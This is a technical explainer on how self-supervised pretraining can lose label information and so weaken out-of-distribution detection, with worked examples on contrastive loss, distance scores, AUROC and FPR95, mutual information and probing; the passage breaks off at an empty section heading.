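# Does self-supervised pretraining discard label-relevant information, and how does that limit out-of-distribution detection?

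## Pretraining without labels and detecting unknown classes

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that do not belong to the known data. Because labels cost money, several research groups have built OOD detectors that use features learned without them.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested whether a network pretrained without labels could help detect unfamiliar facial expressions. They used about 36,000 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or a neutral face. They withheld about a quarter of the expressions and pretrained the network on photographs of the rest, without using the expression labels. The network received two altered copies of every photograph, with random crops,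 flips, rotations and colour changes, and learned to match copies of the same original. The researchers then used the network's features to pick out photographs showing the withheld expressions, and the detector did little better than guessing.

One likely reason is that a network can match two copies of a face photograph by hair, head shape and background, without using the expression. A heatmap of the image regions that most affected the network's output is consistent with this explanation, since the eyebrows and mouth had only a weak effect. But the heatmap is only an illustration. The eyebrows and mouth still had some effect, and a detector can also fail when the features contain the information it needs.

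### Pretext tasks

An image classifier normally learns from labels. People mark each photograph with its class, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Self-supervised methods instead train the network to predict a target made from the data itself, which is called the pretext task (Yang and colleagues call it a surrogate task). Engineers use this task to obtain a representation, the vector of features z that the network computes from an input x on the way to its answer, and have no use for the answers themselves. In ResNet-18, a common image network, z has 512 numbers. A classifier or a detector can then take z as its input, which is why this first stage is called pretraining.

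In contrastive learning the pretext task is the matching of altered copies, or "views". SimCLR, the 2020 method behind the face experiment, works this way. A batch of N images yields 2N views. The network turns each view into a vector u of length one, and for a view i whose partner is j, training lowers the following loss, as Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, set it out:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ) ], with the sum over every view k except i itself.

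The product uᵢ·uⱼ is large when two vectors point the same way, and the constant τ, called the "temperature", controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a view lies much closer to its partner than to the views of other images. The formula doesn't use class labels, so the loss pushes apart views of two happy faces by the same rule as views of a happy face and an angry one.

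Rotation prediction is simpler. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the rotation. This is ordinary four-way classification, except that the labels are the rotations the program applied, so nobody has to annotate the images.

A third family of tasks trains the network to reconstruct its input. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In masked prediction, part of the input is hidden and the network predicts it from the rest. Many language models learn from text in a similar way, by predicting missing words. Some detectors use the reconstructed image directly instead of the features. One that Yang and colleagues tested covers an image with a checkerboard mask, has a generative model fill in the covered squares ten times, and uses the difference between the original and the reconstructions as its score.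 The model is expected to fill in unfamiliar images badly.

### Unknown classes and changed conditions

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for several kinds of novelty. The face experiment uses a label-based definition, in which an input x is OOD if its true class y is not among the classes of the known, or in-distribution (ID), data. A classifier trained on five expressions can only answer with one of those five, so it will misclassify a sixth, and any system that relies on its answer will act on an error.

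*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, distinguishes semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where a change of camera, lighting or style alters the images but the classes stay the same. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a good detector should not flag it as OOD. To test this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the benchmark's in-distribution test data, which made the task much harder for every current approach.

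A detector that works from appearance can therefore wrongly flag a happy face because the camera is new, or wrongly accept a disgusted face because everything else about the photograph is ordinary. Missing label information would produce the second error.

Labels still influence an "unlabelled" detector, because someone decides which photographs count as known. In the face experiment, that choice was based on facial expression. The detector receives the chosen photographs without their labels and has to infer from them a boundary that people drew by class.

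### From frozen features to a detector

Building the detector takes little work once the network is trained. The engineer freezes the network's weights and runs the known data through the network to collect their features. A scoring rule then measures how unusual a new input's features are compared with these, and the detector flags every input that scores above a threshold the engineer picks.

The threshold is set using only the known data, because nobody has examples of the unknown classes in advance. It is usually chosen so that about 95% of known inputs pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scores the n known inputs, sorts the scores, chooses a tolerable error rate α, and takes the score in position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 known images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. Sehwag and colleagues hold out part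 of the known data for this calibration, which is sensible because a network's features may fit its training images more tightly than new images of the same classes.

Two scoring rules recur in this literature, and both are distances. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one and measure how far the new vector z lies from its k-th nearest neighbour among the known ones:

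r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest known vector. With k = 50, a value Sun and colleagues used, an input needs fifty close neighbours to look familiar, so a single odd photograph in the known data cannot make a strange input look familiar. The rule does not require the known data to follow any particular distribution.

The Mahalanobis distance does assume a shape. It treats the known features as one cloud with a centre and a spread. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, write the version that needs no labels as:

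S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The vector μ is the mean of the known features. The matrix Σ is their covariance, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together, plus a small constant on the diagonal that keeps the inverse stable. Unlike ordinary distance, this score divides by the spread of the features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a departure of 5 from the mean adds 0.25 to the score on the first feature and 25 on the second. Sehwag and colleagues found this rescaling important in practice. In their test on two collections of small photographs, the directions in which the known features varied most helped least in telling known from unknown. An older version of the score uses labels to compute a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one.

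The standard baseline for comparison does without distances and needs a classifier trained on labels. Such a classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, and the OOD score is:

1 − MSP(x) = 1 − maxᵧ p(y | x)

The score is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. A face rated 90% likely to be happy scores 0.10, while one whose most likely class gets only 35% scores 0.65. The rule is crude because classifiers can be confident and wrong. That makes it a useful baseline, since a detector trained without labels has gained little from omitting them if it cannot match even a crude rule.

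### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of known and unknown inputs. Suppose it scores 20 photographs of known expressions and 20 of unknown ones. The known photographs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of the unknown photographs, 18 score above 20, one scores 5.5 and one scores 3.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The example contains 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of unknown and known photographs. The 18 high-scoring unknown photographs each score higher than all 20 known ones, which makes 360 pairs. The unknown photograph at 5.5 scores higher than five known ones, and the one at 3.5 scores higher than three. The total is 368 out of 400, an AUROC of 92%. A detector that assigns scores at random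 gets 50%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, does fix a threshold, and here the literature has a trap. The figure depends on which group counts as "positive", and authors disagree:

- Sun and colleagues treat known inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass and count the unknown inputs that slip through with them. In the example, a threshold just above 19 passes 19 of the 20 known photographs and lets in two unknown ones, so FPR95 is 10%.
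- Zhang and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unknown inputs and count the known inputs that it wrongly flags. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 unknown photographs means lowering the threshold to just under 5.5, and 15 known photographs then set off the alarm. FPR95 is 75%.

The detector and its scores are the same under both conventions. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) used the OpenOOD evaluation code, so its FPR95 figures count known inputs wrongly flagged as unknown. The facial-expression paper does not state whether its FPR95 counts errors on known or unknown inputs. A detector that guesses at random scores about 95% under either convention, so a figure close to 95% means failure either way, but comparing mid-range FPR95 figures across papers is unsafe. AUROC avoids this problem because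 it is the same whichever group is treated as positive.

### Entropy and mutual information

AUROC and FPR95 describe a whole detector, features and scoring rule together. To ask about the features alone, researchers turn to information theory.

The entropy of a label, H(y), measures in bits how uncertain one is about it before looking at anything:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Take four expressions, happiness, surprise, anger and sadness, all equally common. The entropy is 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the expression. Now suppose a network computes a feature that is on for happiness and surprise and off for anger and sadness. Once one reads the feature, two equally likely expressions remain, and the uncertainty has dropped to 1 bit. Mutual information is the size of the drop:

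I(y;z) = H(y) − H(y|z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

H(y|z) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known. If the feature indicates the wrong pair one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the feature records hair colour, and each hair colour is equally common across the four expressions, the label and feature are independent, so the uncertainty stays at 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

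Yang and colleagues point out that when features have zero mutual information with the detection task, no scoring rule that works from those features can reduce the uncertainty about it. For example, a nearest-neighbour distance based only on hair colour will not detect a new facial expression, however many photographs it has for comparison. In practice, the mutual information is rarely exactly zero, and a score near chance does not prove that it is, because the scoring rule may be at fault.

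The two remaining questions are how much of the information about a later set of labels a network loses when it pretrains without them, and how that loss affects a detector that uses only the network's features.

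## Information that is absent, hard to read out, or ignored by the detector

A detector that works from a network's features can miss an unknown facial expression for three reasons. The features may contain no information about expression, they may contain it in a form that a simple classifier cannot use, or the detector's scoring rule may give almost no weight to information that such a classifier could use. AUROC can be close to 50% in all three cases, but the remedies differ because a better scoring rule cannot recover missing information, while a network that already captures the information may not need retraining.

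### Sufficient and minimal representations

Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call a representation z of an input x sufficient for a task y when

I(x; y | z) = 0

The left side is the number of bits that the input still adds about the label once z is known. Because the network computes z from x, the label information in the input splits into two parts:

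I(x; y) = I(z; y) + I(x; y | z)

A representation is therefore sufficient exactly when I(z; y) equals I(x; y). The on/off feature from the earlier example, which separates happiness and surprise from anger and sadness, carries only 1 of the 2 bits needed to name the expression, so it is sufficient for telling the two pairs apart but not for identifying the expression.

A complete copy of the photograph is sufficient for every task, so sufficiency alone doesn't require compression. Theorists therefore add a second condition, minimality. A sufficient representation is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation. For the coarser task, the on/off feature is minimal. A feature that names all four expressions is also sufficient, but it keeps a distinction the task doesn't need.

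### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck expresses both aims in one loss, which Yang and colleagues write as:

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the cost of keeping information about the input, the second is the reward for predicting the target, and β sets the exchange rate. For a representation computed from x, Federici and colleagues divide the first term further:

I(x; z) = I(x; z | y) + I(z; y)

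They call I(z; y) predictive information and I(x; z | y) superfluous information.

Suppose photographs differ only in expression and hair colour, each with four equally common values, and that the two are independent. Each is worth 2 bits. Train a network to name the hair colour, with β = 2:

- If z records both, I(x; z) is 4 bits and I(z; y) is 2 bits, so L = 4 − 4 = 0.
- If z records only hair colour, both quantities are 2 bits, so L = 2 − 4 = −2.
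- If z records nothing, L = 0.

The loss is lowest when z drops the expression. Make expression the target and the result reverses, with hair colour now the superfluous part. (With β below 1, recording nothing gives the lowest loss, so β has to be large enough for the network to learn anything.)

"Superfluous" information is thus information that the task in the loss does not need. In self-supervised pretraining, that task is the pretext task, and a later user may need the information it makes superfluous. Federici and colleagues point out that one can remove superfluous information directly only when the labels are available. Without them, safe compression requires an assumption about the later task.

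Contrastive learning uses a second view of the input in place of a label. In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore call a representation z₁ of a view v₁ sufficient when I(z₁; v₂) = I(v₁; v₂), meaning that z₁ keeps all the information v₁ shares with the other view, v₂. They note that the information a video and its soundtrack share may be enough to recognise a person but not to track an object. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pretext tasks that are independent of the labels in their label blindness theorem.

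### Information that the features lack

The data processing inequality says that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. A detector computes a score s from z, and the network computed z from x, so:

I(y; s) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

Let y be a photograph's class, known or unknown, and let z be the network's features for that photograph. If I(y; z) is zero, every score based on z has an AUROC of 50%. Labels for the known photographs don't help as long as the network stays frozen, because a classifier trained with them still has z as its only input for each new photograph.

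The inequality applies to the z that the detector receives, but a network computes many other quantities on the way to z. A vision transformer, for instance, computes a vector for each patch of an image, and engineers often average these vectors into one. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes that networks trained by masked prediction spread much of their useful information across the patches. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) found the same effect in networks trained on bird recordings. Classifiers, including nonlinear ones, did poorly on the averaged vector and better on the full set of patch vectors. Information missing from the average may therefore still be available elsewhere in the network.

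### Information that a simple classifier cannot use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. With unlimited computing power one could decrypt them, so they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans. A realistic reader learns almost nothing from them. To measure what such a reader can use, Xu and colleagues fix a set V of permitted prediction rules and define:

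I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | z)

Here H_V(y | z) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(y | z) that any rule f in V achieves, and H_V(y) is the lowest average for rules in V that do not use z. If V contains every possible rule, the difference H_V(y) − H_V(y | z) is ordinary mutual information.

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, is a common choice for V. Let z consist of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the face be happy when the signs agree and angry when they differ. The two numbers together determine the expression, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither number alone predicts the expression, and a linear (logistic) classifier minimises its average loss by always assigning 50% to each expression, so the usable information is zero. The same classifier could identify every expression correctly if its input were the product of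 the two numbers.

Multiplying the numbers raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because such a step creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their analysis, which counts bits and assumes the representation holds them in the most suitable form.

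Real networks show a milder version. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) describes a 24-block network that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. A linear classifier on its frozen features identified the class of 73.5% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Retraining half of the last block raised this to 79.1%, and retraining the whole block raised it to 81.0%. A contrastive network, MoCo v3, did better under the linear classifier but worse whenever the researchers retrained part of the network, so which network looked more informative depended on the test. Because retraining a block changes z, the gain shows that the information reached the last block but not how much of it the original z retained.

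### Information that a distance score drowns

Suppose a network computes 512 features. For photographs of known expressions, these features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Photographs of an unknown expression differ only in that one feature has mean 2.

A detector that uses only that feature does well. The difference between a random unknown value and a random known one has mean 2 and standard deviation √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

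AUROC = Φ(2 / 1.41) ≈ 92%

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a.

An unlabelled detector does not know which feature matters. Since the known features have mean 0 and no correlations, the squared Mahalanobis score is simply z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₁₂². Its AUROC follows in three steps:

1. The square of a standard Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 2. For known photographs the sum therefore has mean 512 and variance 1,024, which is a standard deviation of 32.
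2. The square of the shifted feature has mean 1 + 2² = 5 and variance 2 + 4 × 2² = 18. For unknown photographs the sum has mean 516 and variance 1,040.
3. The difference between an unknown and a known score has mean 4 and standard deviation √(1,024 + 1,040) ≈ 45.4. Sums of this many terms are nearly Gaussian, so AUROC ≈ Φ(4 / 45.4) ≈ 53.5%.

Squaring causes only a small part of the problem, since the square of the shifted feature alone would still give about 86%. Most of the problem comes from the other 511 features, which add random variation unrelated to expression. The shift would have to be about 8.2 standard deviations for the full score to reach 92%. If half the photographs are unknown, z carries about 0.49 bits of information about whether a given photograph is unknown, and the Mahalanobis score keeps about 0.003 bits.

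*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar simulation with 1,024 features. One feature separated the unknown inputs perfectly, placing them eight standard deviations from the nearest known class, but the Mahalanobis score still reached only 83.13%. The calculation above predicts 83.4% for these numbers.

They found the same pattern in a real network trained with labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The unknown inputs came from a related collection, CIFAR-10. Unknown photographs lay farther out than known ones along the 120 directions in which the known features varied most, and about equally far along the rest. The Mahalanobis score with a separate mean for each class had an AUROC of about 75%. Using only the 76 most variable directions raised it to 79.7%, and adding more directions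 lowered it again. The best result, about 81%, came from subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the known data, which cancels the contribution of features that the classes share. The distance to that single Gaussian alone, which is the label-free version of the score, had an AUROC of 52.88%.

Studies conflict on how to pick the useful directions from the known data. Ren and colleagues' result suggests keeping those with the most variation, but Sehwag and colleagues had found such directions the least useful in their test. Which directions are useful also depends on the unknown data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected the best directions for detecting one set of unknown photographs and found that the same selection made detection worse on two others.

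Nearest-neighbour distances have a related weakness when there are many features. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) derive an error bound containing the term (k/N)^(1/m), for N known inputs and m features. With k = 50, N = 50,000 and m = 512, the term is 0.987, and a thousand times more data lowers it only to 0.973. When they trained a network to rely on a small subset of features for each class, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Their method uses labels and changes the network, so better features may account for part of the gain.

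Distances can also be misleading for reasons other than irrelevant directions. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares two similar image classifiers with Mahalanobis false positive rates of 58.2% and 31.3% on the same unknown photographs. It identifies variation in feature vector length as a strong confounder. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), networks whose classification accuracy differed by more than 10 points often showed no matching difference in detection performance.

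### Telling the three apart

A researcher who has labelled examples of the "unknown" class can test directly whether the frozen features separate known from unknown photographs. The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes z as input, on this task while the network stays fixed. A probe trained only on known classes does not test this, because features that distinguish happiness from anger may not distinguish anger from an unknown class such as disgust.

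| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Detector given the useful direction | Unlabelled distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information absent | Chance | Chance | No such direction exists | Chance |
| Hard to read out | Near chance | Well above chance | Little help from any single direction | Often poor |
| Ignored by the detector | Well above chance | Well above chance | Good | Poor |

Li and colleagues made much of this comparison on four networks trained with ImageNet labels. They treated a linear probe trained on features of both known and unknown data as the ceiling for any detector. They then computed the Mahalanobis score on directions selected using the unknown data, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this selection closed nearly all of the gap to the ceiling, so the original score had failed mainly because it ignored information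 in the features.

They also call the probe's remaining error irreducible. It was still above 5% on a difficult set of unknown photographs for DINOv2 ViT-G, the largest network they tested. But the probe was linear, and a nonlinear one might have done better, so this figure combines errors from absent information with errors from information that is hard to read out.

Nonlinear probes can find much information that linear probes miss. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took features from networks that model atoms and removed everything that a linear rule could predict from chemical composition. A linear probe then explained none of the variation in average atomic mass, while a probe built from decision trees explained 68% to 95%. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust nonlinear probes, because its aim was to measure what remains linearly accessible. But the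 tree result also shows that the information was still in the features. *Growing to See* (2026) uses two- and three-layer probes alongside linear ones to check whether differences between networks persist when the probe is more flexible.

Few-shot tests use a small number of unknown examples. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) trains a linear probe on a small subset of known and unknown inputs and uses its AUROC to measure how separable the two groups are. A high AUROC is strong evidence that the information is present and easy to use, but a low one may only mean that there were too few examples. In the 512-feature example, a detector that estimates the useful direction by averaging the features of unknown photographs has an expected AUROC of about 65% with 10 photographs, 83% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. *GROOD* (2023) gave a detector 100 examples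 of the unknown data and found strong results on datasets very different from the known data but notably weaker results on similar ones. The weaker results could come from any of the three failures.

A probe cannot prove that information is absent from a representation, because a different probe might recover it. Measuring mutual information directly is not a practical alternative. Xu and colleagues note that estimates are unreliable when there are many features, and that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, whatever the true value. The case for absence is stronger when flexible probes with plenty of labelled data also fail, or when there is a theoretical reason to expect absence.

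### Why poor detection does not show absence

Yang and colleagues infer from near-chance detection that the features probably contain little information about the label. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues base a similar inference on Fano's inequality, which links the probability of error P(e) to mutual information:

H_b(e) + P(e) log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

|Y| is the number of possible labels, and H_b(e) is the entropy of whether an error occurs. If the only labels are "known" and "unknown", and both are equally common, this reduces to I(z; y) ≥ 1 − H_b(e). A detector that is wrong 10% of the time shows that z carries at least 0.53 bits. A detector that is wrong half the time shows that z carries at least 0 bits, which is true of any representation.

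Detection performance therefore gives only a lower bound on the information in z, so poor detection does not show that z contains little information. *Domain Feature Collapse* uses the inequality to infer both high information from good separation and low information from poor separation. The second inference would be valid only if the detector made the best possible use of z.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard the difference is to see. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. They attribute this to overlapping features, and a plot of the two main directions of variation shows dogs overlapping with cats. But ResNet-18 has 512 features, and the worked example gives almost the same AUROC for a class that one feature separates well. A two-dimensional plot could easily miss such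 a feature.

The same doubt applies to the facial-expression experiment. Yang and colleagues' two distance scores on the SimCLR features had AUROCs of 52% and 55%. Their ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and the worked example gives an AUROC of 51.8% for that many. Agreement between two distance scores is weak evidence that the information is absent, because irrelevant features can obscure it in both. It is more informative when the scores disagree, since the better one shows that the other left information unused. Barkley and colleagues found such a disagreement with BERT, an older language model, where a global and a local detector each did better on one of two datasets.

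Those face features may still lack information about expression. There is some reason to expect this, because a network can solve the pretext task using hair and background. Training a probe on the same frozen features, with the withheld expressions included, would test this more directly. Yang and colleagues did fit a labelled nearest-neighbour classifier to their features during training, but they used it to choose which version of the network to keep.

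## Which features self-supervised objectives keep and which they drop

Contrastive pretraining can leave label information out of a representation in two ways. First, the two views of an image may not share the information, so encoding it does not help the network match them. Second, the views may share the information, but the network may leave it out because it can match them using other features. Researchers call this second problem feature suppression. Stronger image alterations tend to reduce feature suppression because they disrupt the features that make matching easy, but they also reduce the information the views share, which can make the first problem worse.

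### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, start from a task with a known label y. They compare the information the two views share, I(v₁; v₂), with the information the image holds about the label, I(x; y):

- Too little: I(v₁; v₂) is smaller than I(x; y). Some label information is missing from what the views share, and a network that keeps only shared information loses it.
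- Just enough: I(v₁; y), I(v₂; y), I(v₁; v₂) and I(x; y) are all equal. The views share all the label information and nothing else.
- Too much: I(v₁; v₂) is larger than I(x; y). The network also records irrelevant details, which can make a later classifier generalise worse.

Two views can share the right number of bits and still be useless for the task. For example, naming one of four expressions takes 2 bits, but 2 shared bits about hair colour don't help. The equalities in the middle case rule out such views.

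Tian and colleagues varied how much information pairs of small patches shared by cutting them from the same photograph at increasing distances. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. As the offset grew from 64 to 384 pixels, accuracy on two other image collections rose to a peak at 128 pixels and then fell. Changing the strength of random crops and colour changes on ImageNet produced the same rise and fall.

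They also built a dataset in which a handwritten digit moves across a background photograph. The first view was a sequence of video frames, and the second was a single image that matched the video only in the factors they chose. The table shows the errors of linear classifiers trained on the frozen features. There are ten digits and ten kinds of background, so random guessing gives an error of about 90%.

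| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Network trained with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the views share a single factor, the classifiers predict that factor best and mostly fail on the others. The exception is digit classification when the views share only position. Its error of 57.9% is well below chance, so the network kept some information about the digit even though the views did not share it. Perhaps the network had to recognise strokes to locate them.

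### The information that only one view holds

Wang and colleagues put a size on the loss. Let T be the label of a later task, and let z_min be the minimal sufficient representation of the first view, which they take to record exactly what the two views share. Then:

I(v₁; T) = I(z_min; T) + I(v₁; T | v₂)

The left side is everything the first view says about the task. The last term is the part that the second view lacks, and z_min loses all of it. The identity follows in two steps if the second view says nothing about T that the first does not:

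1. The label information splits, as for any representation, into a kept and a lost part: I(v₁; T) = I(z_min; T) + I(v₁; T | z_min).
2. Once z_min is known, whatever else v₂ contains is unrelated to v₁ and T. Knowing v₂ therefore has the same effect as knowing z_min, and I(v₁; T | z_min) = I(v₁; T | v₂).

Suppose the first view is an original photograph of a face and the second is a copy in which a program has changed the hair to a random colour. Half the people smile, so whether a person smiles carries 1 bit of information. Four hair colours are equally common, so hair colour carries 2 bits. Smiling and hair colour are independent.

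- For the smile, I(v₁; T) is 1 bit. The copy also shows the smile, so I(v₁; T | v₂) is zero and z_min keeps the whole bit.
- For hair colour, I(v₁; T) is 2 bits. The copy says nothing about the original colour, so I(v₁; T | v₂) is also 2 bits and z_min keeps none.

The result is less clear-cut when the alteration is milder. Suppose the program picks a random colour for only half of the copies and leaves the rest alone. The views now share about 0.45 bits of information about hair colour, and the identity implies that z_min holds only that much. But the original colour is still the best guess for the copy's colour, so a representation that predicts the copy as well as possible must record all 2 bits of the original colour. The identity fails here because it assumes that z_min holds only shared information. Colour changes that weaken a feature without erasing it need not remove it from an ideal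 representation, although a network with room for only a few features may still drop it.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a term to the objective that raises I(z; v), the information a representation keeps about its own view. In one version the network also has to reconstruct the view from z. They tested this with SimCLR and a linear classifier:

| Pretraining data | Test data | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
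|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76% | 85.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 29.52% | 33.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.81% | 54.16% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.25% | 94.73% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01% | 61.60% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.86% | 63.56% |

The gains are large on other datasets and almost nil on the dataset used for pretraining. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information usually matters for tasks from another domain but may not matter for the training dataset's labels. Similarly, longer training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered average accuracy on the other datasets. Because these results were all measured with a linear classifier, some of the gain may come from making existing information easier to read out.

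The remedy is indirect because nobody knows during pretraining which information a later task will need. Colour, texture and orientation are nuisances for recognising a cat, but *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) points out that ignoring such variation hurts performance when it carries the signal. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) derives, for a simplified class of models, the image alterations that would produce a desired representation. The engineer must specify that representation first, which requires knowledge that is missing when pretraining without labels.

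### Captured posterior energy

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, replace the question of whether views share a label with a measure of how much of the label survives. Their starting point is how stable a feature is from one view to the other. For any function f of an image, they define a two-view operator, written M below:

(Mf)(x) = E[ f(v₂) | v₁ = x ]

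The operator gives the average value of the feature in the second view when the first view is x. Some functions, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, come out of this averaging unchanged except for a scale factor λ:

Mψⱼ = λⱼψⱼ

The factor λⱼ is the correlation between the feature's values in the two views. It is 1 if the image alterations never affect the feature and 0 if the feature's value in one view gives no information about its value in the other.

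Luthra and colleagues then analyse an idealised objective. The network computes r uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, and training makes their values agree as closely as possible across views. They prove that the best solution consists of the r most stable functions, or combinations of them. This is close to canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for finding what two sets of measurements have in common. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the same link, where the common factor is the content that an alteration preserves.

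Suppose a photograph has three independent yes-or-no properties: whether the person is smiling, the background is indoors, and the hair is dark. Each view keeps the smile with probability 0.95, the background with probability 0.9 and the hair colour with probability 0.5, and otherwise shows a random value. Each property's correlation between views, λ, is the square of its probability, so λ is about 0.90 for the smile, 0.81 for the background and 0.25 for the hair. A network with two features records the smile and the background. A third feature records the product of those two, which has a λ of about 0.73, and only a fourth records hair colour.

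Labels come in after training. Let Y be a label that is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, and let η(x) = E[Y | x] be its posterior score. The score is close to +1 or −1 where the image settles the label and 0 where it says nothing. The captured posterior energy is:

B = β₁² + β₂² + … + βᵣ², where βⱼ = E[ η(x) ψⱼ(x) ]

Dividing B by the average of η² gives the share of the label signal that the network captures. If η = 0.8ψ₁ + 0.6ψ₅, a network with four features captures 0.8² = 0.64 of a total of 1, or 64%, and a network with five features captures all of it. Both networks fully capture a label that depends only on ψ₂. The same representation can therefore be good for one task, mediocre for another and useless for a third, depending on which features each label uses.

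B also limits the error of a simple classifier. The classifier averages the features of m labelled examples from each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Luthra and colleagues prove that:

error ≤ 1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

The term 1 − B comes from label signal that the features do not capture, and the other two terms come from having few examples. With 100 examples per class, the bound is 39.6% for the four-feature network in the example and 4% for the five-feature network.

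B measures only what a weighted sum of the features can express, so a low B does not show that the information is absent. In the photograph example, the network with two features has B = 0 for a label that depends on whether the smile and the background agree, even though those features determine the label.

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory mainly on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two networks on it without labels and also used three that others had pretrained on ImageNet. For the most recoverable attributes, B approached 1 with a moderate number of features, while the average over all 40 attributes stayed lower. The theory also predicts that a class's variance along the line between the two class averages, divided by the squared distance between them, is (1 − B)/(2B). They estimated B on half of the data and measured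 this ratio on the other half, and the predicted and measured values agreed over more than two orders of magnitude.

For the attribute "male or female", the new bound on the error fell from 49.0% with one example per class to 25.3% with five, 19.0% with 100 and 16.1% with 500. Three earlier bounds stayed above 100%, so they were uninformative. Observed errors remained below the new bound in every configuration tested.

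The evidence is weaker for the central claim, that stability across views decides which information the features keep. The researchers searched each network's features for the most stable directions, without using labels, and calculated how much label signal those directions hold. For the ImageNet networks, the result typically differed from the full representation's B by less than 0.05. This shows that the label signal in the features lies mostly in stable directions, but not why other information never reached the features. For the two networks trained on faces, the stable directions covered nearly the whole space, so close agreement is unsurprising.

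Tests on two sets of computer-generated shapes, with 20,480 and 144,000 images, gave the same general pattern. But both views of each shape were identical, so these tests check the formulas, not which properties survive when an image is altered.

### Easy features that suppress others

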